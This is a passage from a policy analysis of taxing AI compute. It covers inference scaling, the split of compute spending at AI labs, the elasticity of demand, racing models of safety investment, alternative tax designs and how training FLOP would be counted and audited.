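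Developers outside the tax would benefit from any faster progress without paying the tax. Mertens and colleagues find that shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the gains in small, efficient models, so perhaps half of a new improvement spreads quickly and the rest stays secret for a while. Suppose taxed developers cause $1,000 million of expected harm and untaxed ones $400 million, and the tax reduces the first figure to $800 million. Total expected harm would rise only if cheaper methods increased the harm from untaxed developers by more than half. An increase that large is hard to imagine for someone who mainly fears a single frontier model escaping control, but easier for someone who mainly fears that many small groups will be able to train a model that helps with biological weapons.

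If AI systems take over AI research, faster efficiency gains could also make AI progress more likely to accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and no additional human researchers. This requires, among other things, that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the research a given amount of compute can do. The paper's central estimate is slightly more than a doubling, with a wide margin of error, and progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations. It accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

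Tadepalli's simulations vary how much improvement a given amount of research produces, whereas a tax would mainly change how much research developers do. The simulations therefore don't show that a tax that encouraged efficiency research would cause runaway progress. More research would make any acceleration start sooner, but it would not cause one if the returns to research were too low. The danger would be greatest if those returns were already high, developers barely reduced their training, and the government left their experiments untaxed.

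## Compute spent outside the counted training run

Algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from each FLOP in a training run, and they can also use compute outside that run. Before the final run, they can use it for experiments and to generate synthetic training data. Afterward, they can let the finished model reason for longer or make many attempts at the same task. A tax that counts only one training run would miss most of this additional compute.

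### More capability from the same weights

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spending more inference compute on a task. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes many independent attempts, and a vote or a test then picks one. Each tenfold increase in inference compute often adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

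Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 5 per cent of its attempts. The probability of at least one success is 64 per cent in 20 independent attempts and over 99 per cent in 100. The attacker can find a working attack by trying each one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. A biological weapon design is much harder to check, so many attempts would probably help less there.

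In the Lyptus Research cyber tests described earlier, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million more than tripled its time horizon, with the same weights. If time horizons double every six months, roughly the pace Lyptus found for cyberattack skills, that gain equals more than ten months of progress.

Even if the tax covered inference, it would be nearly the same for both budgets. If the model used a hypothetical 500 billion parameters per token, the extra eight million tokens would take 8 × 10^18 FLOP. At $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, the tax on them would be $16.

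### At deployment or during training

Ord separates inference at deployment, which improves the answer to a particular request, from inference during training, which produces better answers to train the next model on. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used both. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead. After training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without the search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with it.

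During training, AlphaGo Zero used the search to play 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which made the network play better without the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. Ord thinks developers might be able to improve language models rapidly in the same way, but says none has visibly succeeded so far.

Inference during training is part of building the model, so a compute tax can cover it if the law counts the compute that generates training data. Ord says this inference already counts towards the European Union's threshold. But European oversight starts only when a developer puts the model on the market, so a company could keep improving an unreleased model without oversight. A tax could instead fall due as the developer uses the compute.

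Inference at deployment is harder to cover. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute. At a rate of $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, its developer would owe $2 million, while the developer of the larger model would owe $2 billion.

Ord made the same point more strongly in an earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published in February. There he wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By October, it only "complicates" them. The February version also offered a rule of thumb:

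effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The October version drops the formula and says that ten times more inference can be worth three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. At those rates, the model in the example would match one trained with 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP, unless its gains levelled off first.

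In October, Ord added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among them. This argument works well for a threshold, which only has to pick out the models likely to be most capable, but less well for a tax, which also has to get the ratio between their tax bills roughly right.

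A tax on training alone would also encourage developers to replace training with inference. Suppose a developer spends $1,000 million on training compute and $700 million on inference, the cheapest mix under the February formula. If a tax then doubles the price of training compute, the developer can keep the same capability by cutting training by 25 per cent and increasing inference by 50 per cent. This lowers its tax from $1,000 million to about $750 million and raises its pre-tax spending on compute by about $100 million. The formula ignores plateaus and the higher running costs of larger models, so it is too simple to predict what a real developer would do, but the incentive doesn't depend on the exact weight in the formula.

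### Where the compute budget goes

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, when OpenAI rented nearly all its computing power from cloud companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the cost of the final training runs at about $500 million.

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5bn | 7% |
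| Other research and development | $4.5bn | 66% |
| Serving customers | $1.8bn | 26% |

A tax on final runs would have covered about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending, or a tenth of what it spent on research and development. The rest of the research budget paid for experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and models that OpenAI never released.

These figures are rough. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If the true period was three, the share for final runs falls only from 7.4 to 6.4 per cent. The cost of GPT-4.5 is a bigger source of uncertainty, because Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. Combining its low estimates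 gives a cost of about $130 million, and combining its high ones gives about $1.2 billion, which would be 17 per cent of all OpenAI's compute spending.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. These percentages might be higher in FLOP than in dollars, because chips often sit idle during experiments. If OpenAI's final runs used its chips twice as efficiently as its other research did, they would make up about 18 per cent of its research FLOP.

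More recent accounts do not separate final training runs from other research and development. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on all research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft. The figures come from audited documents that Zitron obtained for *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026).

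Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving paying customers, while at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The $5.93 billion figure is partly the outlet's estimate. If final training runs took a tenth of it, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, a tax on those runs would cover less than 7 per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending.

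Existing rules offer no model for taxing compute spent outside the counted training run. In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's frontier AI code of practice, and found that training compute triggers the obligations in all three and that none attaches a duty to inference. That is a small sample, since the American order no longer applies and the British code is not law. Ord points out, however, that the code of practice for the EU Act requires developers of covered models to account for inference compute. So inference compute matters under the European rules, but only after a model is covered.

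### Counting all post-training compute

The simplest fix is to also count the compute a developer uses on a model after pre-training. Until recently this would have made little difference, but xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Ord estimates that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP. At the $2 million rate, a tax on pre-training alone would miss $200 million, about half the tax due on both stages.

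Counting post-training makes the FLOP total more accurate, but it may not make the tax track danger more closely. Ord thinks the large amount of reinforcement learning used on Grok 4 did not improve it much, whereas GPT-5 owed much of its improvement to post-training. Taxing pre-training and post-training FLOP at the same rate would therefore overcharge Grok 4's developer and undercharge GPT-5's, though it would remove the tax incentive to move work from one stage to the other.

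Denain and Wu's figures for final runs already include post-training, so the repair also leaves most of the research budget untaxed. To cover more, the law would have to specify which earlier work belongs to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the difficulties. They ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, the compute lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and experimental training that adds nothing. If models learn continuously while customers use them, all inference might count as training. And if one model discovers a better design for the next, lawmakers would have to decide whether the first model's compute belongs to the second.

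This repair would tax harmless work, including translation training, routine updates and teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. If refusal training took 1 per cent as much compute as a 5 × 10^26 FLOP pre-training run, the tax on it would be $10 million, which a developer could avoid by skipping that training and leaving its model less safe.

### An index of training and inference

Ord's February formula could serve as a tax base. The government would set a standard amount of inference per task. It would then take the base-10 logarithm of a model's training FLOP, add 0.7 for each tenfold increase in inference above the standard, and convert the result back into FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 100 times the standard amount of inference would score 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 26.4, or about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. At $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, its developer would owe about $500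 million instead of $20 million.

According to the February version, a tenfold increase in inference is often worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude, so the right weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The table shows how much the choice of weight matters.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Inference per task | Tax on training alone | Index tax, weight 0.5 | Index tax, weight 0.7 | Index tax, weight 1 |
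|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Standard | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| 10^25 | 100 times standard | $20m | $200m | $500m | $2,000m |
| 10^24 | 10,000 times standard | $2m | $200m | $1,260m | $20,000m |

With the right weight, the index would correct a very large error in a tax on training compute alone. But the right weight depends on the task, and the model in the last row might stop improving long before it had used 10,000 times the standard amount of compute. Setting the weight at 1 instead of 0.5 would raise its developer's tax a hundredfold.

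Ord raised another objection in February. Existing thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, but this one would also depend on how people used the model. A mathematician who ran a model on one proof for a week would raise its score as much as an attacker would. If the developer had published the weights, it might not know about that use. Taxing each product at the highest setting its developer offers would fix the bill. But it would also charge for users who never choose that setting, and it would miss people who run the weights themselves.

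Ord suggests a simpler version, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. A tax that exempted models below these thresholds would cover DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also cover harmless reasoning models of the same size, and developers would argue about how much reasoning training qualifies a model for the lower threshold. Still, this is the only version accounting for inference that a tax office could plausibly apply, because it depends on how the developer trained the model rather than on how each customer uses it.

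### Taxing a company's research compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid questions about individual models by regulating the companies that build them. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI, and they also suggest a version based only on compute spending. They propose these thresholds as triggers for duties such as disclosure, not as a tax base, but a government could tax the same research compute.

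In 2024, such a tax would have covered $5 billion of OpenAI's compute spending instead of $500 million. It would have covered experiments, failed runs and synthetic data without anyone having to assign them to a model. It could also cover agents that a developer runs for its own research, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Taxing all research compute allows a lower rate than taxing only final training runs. To collect $500 million from OpenAI in 2024, a government would have needed a 100 per cent tax on final runs but only a 10 per cent tax on all research compute. Moving $50 million of work out of the final run would save OpenAI $50 million under the first tax and nothing under the second. However, the lower rate gives the developer less reason to restrain the final run, because cancelling a $100 million run would save $10 million in tax instead of $100 million.

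Total research compute is also a poor guide to the danger of any one model. A company that spends $1 billion on a single very powerful agent would owe the same tax as one that spends $1 billion on safety research and thousands of small experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40 per cent of the company's spending on final training runs, which would also be taxed under a broad definition of AI research. The definition matters even more for large technology companies, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not go to frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their definition to work aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, which would leave out most recommendation systems and specialised biological tools.

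Companies would have some ways to avoid the tax. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, so an auditor would have to separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers. A developer might also divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such splitting would be easy to spot in so small an industry, and they point to tests of common control that banking regulators already use.

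A harder problem is that a tax would use the trigger proposed for regulating companies without bringing most of the benefits of regulation. The case for regulating companies rests partly on dangers that don't come from a model's properties, such as a poorly guarded algorithmic secret or an employee who sabotages security systems. A regulator could require better protection against both, but a tax on research compute would do nothing about either unless it came with discounts for good security.

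A company-level tax would also miss smaller developers. If it started at $1 billion of research compute a year, it would not apply to MiniMax, which spent $141 million, or Z.ai, which spent $216 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. The tax would not cover the extra inference that customers buy, either. Taxing that inference would still require one of the deployment taxes discussed earlier.

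## How large the tax must be to change what developers do

The tax reduces risk only if it changes a developer's decisions, whichever compute the government counts. A developer decides whether to train a model, how large to make the run, when to start it and how much to spend on safety. A rate high enough to shrink the run may not change the other decisions.

### What developers can afford

GPT-4's training run, the costliest publicly known in early 2024, cost OpenAI about $40 million in energy and wear on the chips. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has since risen about tenfold, to hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly doubling each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives faster growth of 3.5-fold a year. Missing cost estimates for recent closed models might explain the difference.

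A 100 per cent tax on a $500 million training run would cost $500 million. The table compares that with the finances of Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026. The compute bill comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the revenue from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), the cash from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and the market value from Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The quarterly figures are unaudited.

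| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount | $500m tax as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, third quarter | Nearly $10bn | 5% |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17bn | 3% |
| Money on hand | $131bn | 0.4% |
| Value at listing | $1,500bn | 0.03% |

The Business Times mentions "an additional US$5 billion" of computing costs in the third quarter, apparently counted differently from Epoch AI's figure.

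A tax on all training and research compute would cost much more. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, so a 100 per cent tax would have taken nearly all of its $4.5 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2026, the same tax would have cost at least $5.9 billion by the Tom's Hardware estimate, but revenue had grown to $16.3 billion. The tax would have increased Anthropic's operating loss from $0.7 billion to at least $6.6 billion. With $131 billion on hand, the company could bear losses of that size for years.

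The companies that supply the computing power are richer still. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Even a $500 million tax on each of ten frontier runs a year would total less than 1 per cent of that.

### From a tax rate to a delay

Whether developers can afford the tax is a different matter from how much they would cut back. That depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which developers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity stays constant, a tax rate of t has this effect:

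compute with the tax = compute without it × (1 + t)^(−e)

A 100 per cent tax doubles the price of training compute. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, developers buy 2^(−0.5), or 71 per cent, of the compute they would have bought without the tax. If e is 1, they buy half.

Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so developers would soon make up the compute they lost to the tax. The delay in months is 12 × e × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln 5, where e is the price elasticity of demand for compute (as a positive number) and t is the tax rate. The table shows the cut in compute, with the delay in brackets.

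| Tax rate | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% (0.1 months) | 5% (0.4 months) | 9% (0.7 months) |
| 100% | 13% (1.0 months) | 29% (2.6 months) | 50% (5.2 months) |
| 300% | 24% (2.1 months) | 50% (5.2 months) | 75% (10.3 months) |
| 900% | 37% (3.4 months) | 68% (8.6 months) | 90% (17.2 months) |

Each delay happens only once, because compute still grows fivefold a year under the tax and reaches each level a few months late. A 100 per cent tax would delay the frontier by less time than the longest worthwhile training run, which Epoch AI puts at about nine months. Capabilities would be delayed even less, because methods also improve.

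A one-year delay would require a tax of 400 per cent if e is 1 and 2,400 per cent if e is 0.5. Slowing growth is harder, because the tax rate has to keep rising. To cut growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the price including tax would have to double every year if e is 1 and quadruple if e is 0.5. After three years, the tax would be 700 per cent in the first case and 6,300 per cent in the second.

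The $2 million per 10^24 FLOP used in earlier examples is already a heavy tax by this measure. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^24 FLOP cost about $0.7 million, so the tax rate is 286 per cent. It would cut compute use by about half if e is 0.5, and by about three-quarters if e is 1. Compute has since become cheaper. If rental prices have fallen in line with the 49 per cent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports, the same charge would now exceed 600 per cent.

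### Nobody has measured the elasticity

No published estimate of the elasticity of demand for training compute seems to exist. The values in the table are guesses.

The closest empirical estimate is of how price affects the use of finished models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could compare sales at different prices while holding the model constant. A 1 per cent higher price was associated with about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens sold.

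That figure is too high for the market as a whole, because a customer who leaves one seller usually buys the same tokens from another. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity of total demand is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some customers, partly on price. A company that needs to train a frontier model cannot switch to a cheaper seller of the same thing.

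Past trends are even less help. Compute per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year while training compute grew fivefold, which would imply an elasticity of about 4 if cheaper compute explained all the growth. But developers also bought more because their products improved and investors gave them more money. Axios calls the growth in AI use a "Classic Jevons Paradox", meaning that cheaper compute leads people to spend more on it in total. That would require an elasticity above 1, which Demirer and colleagues doubt for the short run. Fortune (2026) also reports, using an index from the payments company Ramp, that cheaper tokens have not led to a surge in demand for the best models.

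### Racing for a large prize

A developer that sells more tokens has more to gain from a better model. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that the price a developer can charge per token rises with the quality of its model and falls with the number of tokens it sells. Suppose that doubling a $350 million training run would let a developer charge 50 cents more per million tokens, and that it sells 10^15 tokens while the model is current. The better model would bring in another $500 million. That exceeds the extra $350 million in training costs without a tax, but not the $700 million it would cost with a 100 per cent tax. If the developer sold four times as many tokens for the same price increase, it would gain $2 billion, and only a tax above about 470 per cent would stop it from doubling the run.

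Competition also makes developers less responsive to a tax. Suppose a lone developer's revenue rises with the square root of its compute. If the price of compute doubles, it cuts its compute by 75 per cent. Two equal rivals competing for a fixed prize would each cut theirs by only 50 per cent, if each one's performance rises with the square root of its compute and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. The rivals cut less because one that trains less loses some of its chance of winning to the other.

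In this simple race, the size of the prize affects how much compute the rivals buy, but not the percentage by which a tax reduces it. The prize matters more to the decision whether to train at all. If a $500 million run raises a developer's chance of winning a $1.5 trillion business by one percentage point, the run is worth $15 billion to the developer, and the tax would have to exceed 2,900 per cent to stop it. If the developer paid a lower tax and trained anyway, the government could not conclude that the run was worth its risk to society, because part of the prize is business that a rival would otherwise have had.

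A tax also has little effect on when developers train. If compute gets 1.49 times cheaper each year, a developer could save a third of the cost of a $500 million run, about $164 million, by waiting a year. Frontier developers rarely wait, presumably because being early is worth more than the saving. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026, according to The Business Times. If releasing a model a month late delayed that growth by a month, Anthropic would lose about $830 million of revenue in each month that followed.

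A 100 per cent tax on spending would double the saving from waiting a year, to $329 million, but a fixed charge per FLOP would not change it, because the developer would owe the same tax next year. If a legislature announced either tax a year in advance, developers would have a reason to train sooner.

Companies' statements about racing are consistent with a low response to price. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. But its timing can also change for reasons other than money. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

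### Tight budgets and scarce chips

A developer's response also depends on what currently limits how much compute it buys. A small laboratory with $5 million for compute and no way to get more will buy half as much when the price doubles, so its elasticity is 1. The largest developers don't seem to be in this position. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its example and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A uniform tax would therefore most affect the developers with the least money, whether or not they are the dangerous ones.

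The frontier companies are short of chips. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free up compute and that Anthropic rations use during busy hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has. For such a company, the real cost of a training run is the revenue the same chips could have earned serving customers.

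The sales a developer loses by using compute for training can be worth several times the compute's rental price. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from $2.4 billion of compute spent on serving customers, or about $6.80 per dollar. If an extra dollar of serving compute would earn as much, then a dollar of compute used for training costs Anthropic $6.80 in lost sales, and a 100 per cent tax raises this by 15 per cent, to $7.80. Anthropic would then cut its training compute by only 13 per cent if e is 1, and by 7 per cent if e is 0.5. Extra serving compute probably earns less than the average, so the true effect would be larger than this but smaller than the table shows.

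A shortage also changes who pays. If the government taxed every use of AI chips, their owners would bear the tax and the amount of computing would hardly fall, because the number of chips can't change quickly and owners would have to lower the rent until customers took them all again. If the tax covered only frontier training, developers would bear nearly all of it. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute goes to other uses, so owners could rent to someone else instead of cutting their prices. Anthropic would have to pay in any case, unless its contracts let it pass the tax back to its suppliers, because it has already committed to nearly $900 billion of computing capacity.

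### How the price of compute affects safety

A developer that trains less might also spend less on safety. The model by Jensen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives the conditions under which this makes a disaster more likely. Each developer splits its compute between performance and safety, with these results:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

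A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The remaining number, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. If θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety, and if it is negative, more powerful systems are easier to make safe.

Safety is expressed as odds, so a developer with a safety of 9 has a 9 in 10 chance of not causing a disaster. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner collects a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in a second version only the winner can. Each developer chooses the two amounts of compute that suit it best, given what the others choose. Jensen and colleagues used a computer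 to search for the point at which no developer would gain by changing its choice.

They found that when the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. If developers halve both kinds of compute, having less safety compute divides safety by 2^α, while having weaker systems multiplies it by 2^(θβ), so safety rises only if θβ is greater than α. The table applies this to two developers that each start with a safety of 9, with α and β both at 0.5. It keeps the split between the two kinds of compute fixed, although developers in the full model can change it.

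| θ | Safety of each developer after the cut | Chance of no disaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 81% → 78% |
| 1 | 9 | 81% → 81% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 81% → 86% |

So the same tax can raise or lower the risk, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for catastrophic AI. Someone who thinks that much more powerful systems will be very hard to control should expect θ to be high and the tax to help. If the tax exempted safety compute, and developers did not relabel other work to qualify, any resulting cut would fall only on performance compute and would improve safety whenever θ is positive.

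Differences between developers complicate the result. Jensen and colleagues studied subsidies, but a tax exemption or lower rate also gives one developer cheaper compute than its rivals. When more performance makes safety much harder, cheaper compute for one developer at first lowers overall safety. Safety rises only when the advantage is enormous, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about losing and can spend on safety instead.

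They also modelled a leader twice as productive as its rival, and halved the compute price for one or both. At high values of θ, a discount for the leader did less damage than one for the laggard, and no discount was best. This counts against exempting smaller runs, because an exemption gives laggards cheaper compute when a tax on everyone would do the most good, and brings them close enough to the leader for both to cut corners.

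In the model, taxing a careful developer less than a reckless one reduces the risk of disaster only in some cases. When only the winner can cause a disaster, cheaper compute for the careful developer helps if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the rival is only somewhat less careful, it can increase the risk, because the rival cuts more corners to keep up. When the careful developer is the one that fears a disaster more, it is often better to help the less fearful developer, because its carelessness comes partly from the pressure to win.

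Compute is the model's only input, so developers can't respond to a tax by hiring more safety researchers. They also can't enter or leave the race, so the model can't be used to predict whether a tax would stop a developer from training. It covers a single period, so it can't represent delay, and the prize doesn't grow with performance. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical cases rather than by proving them, and they acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

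Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. Jensen prefers taxes or subsidies that depend on what the developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit.

### A flat rate, a rising rate and a charge per run

How the tax scales with compute determines which decision it affects most. The table compares three versions that each charge $500 million for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The flat rate is $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the rising rate makes the bill grow with the square of the compute, and the charge per run is the same for runs of any size.

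| Training compute (FLOP) | Flat rate | Rising rate | Charge per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $200m | $80m | $500m |
| 5 × 10^26 | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| 10^27 | $1,000m | $2,000m | $500m |

A developer that plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and considers doubling it would pay $350 million for the extra compute at 2024 prices. Including tax, doubling would cost $850 million under the flat rate, $1,850 million under the rising rate and still $350 million under the charge per run. The rising rate therefore does the most to limit the size of runs for the same initial bill. Thezvi favours a rising rate because he thinks the greatest danger is training that scales too far.

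The charge per run affects only whether a developer trains. A smaller developer that expects to earn $300 million before tax from a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would go ahead under the other two versions but not this one. The charge would deter some developers behind the leader without changing the leader's plans. It would also shrink quickly relative to the cost of a run. If frontier runs keep getting 3.5 times more expensive each year, $500 million would fall from 100 per cent of the cost of a run to 29 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after two.

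Developers could also respond to the tax by combining or splitting training runs. Two runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP owe $1,000 million in total under every version. Combining them into one run of 10^27 FLOP leaves the tax unchanged under the flat rate, saves $500 million under the charge per run and costs another $1,000 million under the rising rate. A charge per run therefore encourages fewer, larger models, the opposite of what most supporters of the tax want. A rising rate encourages developers to spread their compute over several models, or to report one model as several.

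The choice also affects the race between developers. A rising rate costs the leader more than the followers and narrows the gap between them, which in the model by Jensen and colleagues can push all of them to cut corners on safety if θ is high. A charge per run has the opposite effect. Neither gives a developer that has decided on its run a direct reason to make the model safer, but the partial refund described earlier would. If passing the inspection returned half of the $500 million, a developer would gain by spending anything up to $250 million on the safeguards needed to pass, even if the tax had not changed the size of its run.

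## Collecting the tax: returns, cloud records and audits

A developer that owes $1 billion in tax on a training run has a good reason to report a smaller run. Income-tax authorities have the same problem with wages, and they deal with it mostly by getting the figures from employers as well as workers. A compute tax could work similarly. The developer would file a return, the data-centre operator would report how many chips the developer used and for how long, and the tax authority would compare the two and audit cases where they didn't match.

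Faivre and Cen argue that taxes have an advantage over newer kinds of AI regulation because companies already know how to file returns and governments know how to audit them. But FLOP don't appear in a company's accounts, so someone has to calculate them.

### Two ways to count one run

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 1.7 trillion parameters on 49 trillion tokens, using 100,000 rented Nvidia H100 chips for 146 days. It can calculate the compute from the model's design and data, using the rule of thumb:

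6 × (1.7 × 10^12) × (4.9 × 10^13) ≈ 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Or it can start from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, which is 9.89 × 10^14 for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If utilisation is 40 per cent, the hardware method gives:

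100,000 × (1.26 × 10^7) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The two results match only because 40 per cent is the right figure for this invented run. The table gives the results for other figures, at $2 million per 10^24 FLOP.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 × 10^26 | $749m |
| 40% | 5.0 × 10^26 | $998m |
| 50% | 6.2 × 10^26 | $1,248m |
| 95% | 1.2 × 10^27 | $2,370m |

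Each percentage point is worth about $25 million. The mistake in the last row is easy to make because monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is doing anything. That share can be 95 per cent when the chip is running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method. Each of its eight worked examples uses only one, and the two based on hardware assume 50 per cent utilisation. For this run, that assumption would add $250 million to the tax.

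The design-based method can also give wrong results. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so putting its full parameter count into the formula would overstate its compute 18-fold. An auditor should therefore ask for both calculations and find out why they differ.

### What the European guidelines count

The developer also has to decide which operations count toward the model's training compute. For models that might pose systemic risk, the Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

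The table applies the guidelines to the run above, with invented figures for the work around it.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Does the European count include it? | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | $1,000m |
| Private synthetic data | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | $100m |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | $300m |
| Training a larger model to distil from | 10^26 | No | $200m |
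| Safety tests and other evaluations | 5 × 10^24 | No | $10m |

The developer would owe $1.1 billion by the European count and $1.61 billion if the tax covered everything. It is sensible to leave out safety tests, since a tax shouldn't discourage them, but leaving out the larger model's training is harder to defend because developers could then easily lower their bill through distillation.

The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. This margin is reasonable for a threshold, since most models are far above or below it. Under a tax, a developer that had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP could report 3.85 × 10^26, stay within the margin and save $231 million. The Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions, which an auditor could at least start by checking.

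A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission admits that few modifications may be that large at present. If a tax used the same rule, the bill for modifying Llama 3.1 405B would jump from nothing to $24 million at the cut-off. Companies could also avoid the tax by modifying a model one after another. If the law compared each addition only with the model it started from, three companies could each add 30 per cent to a model that began at 10^26 FLOP. Together they would more than double its compute and avoid $239 million in tax.

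### Records from the cloud company

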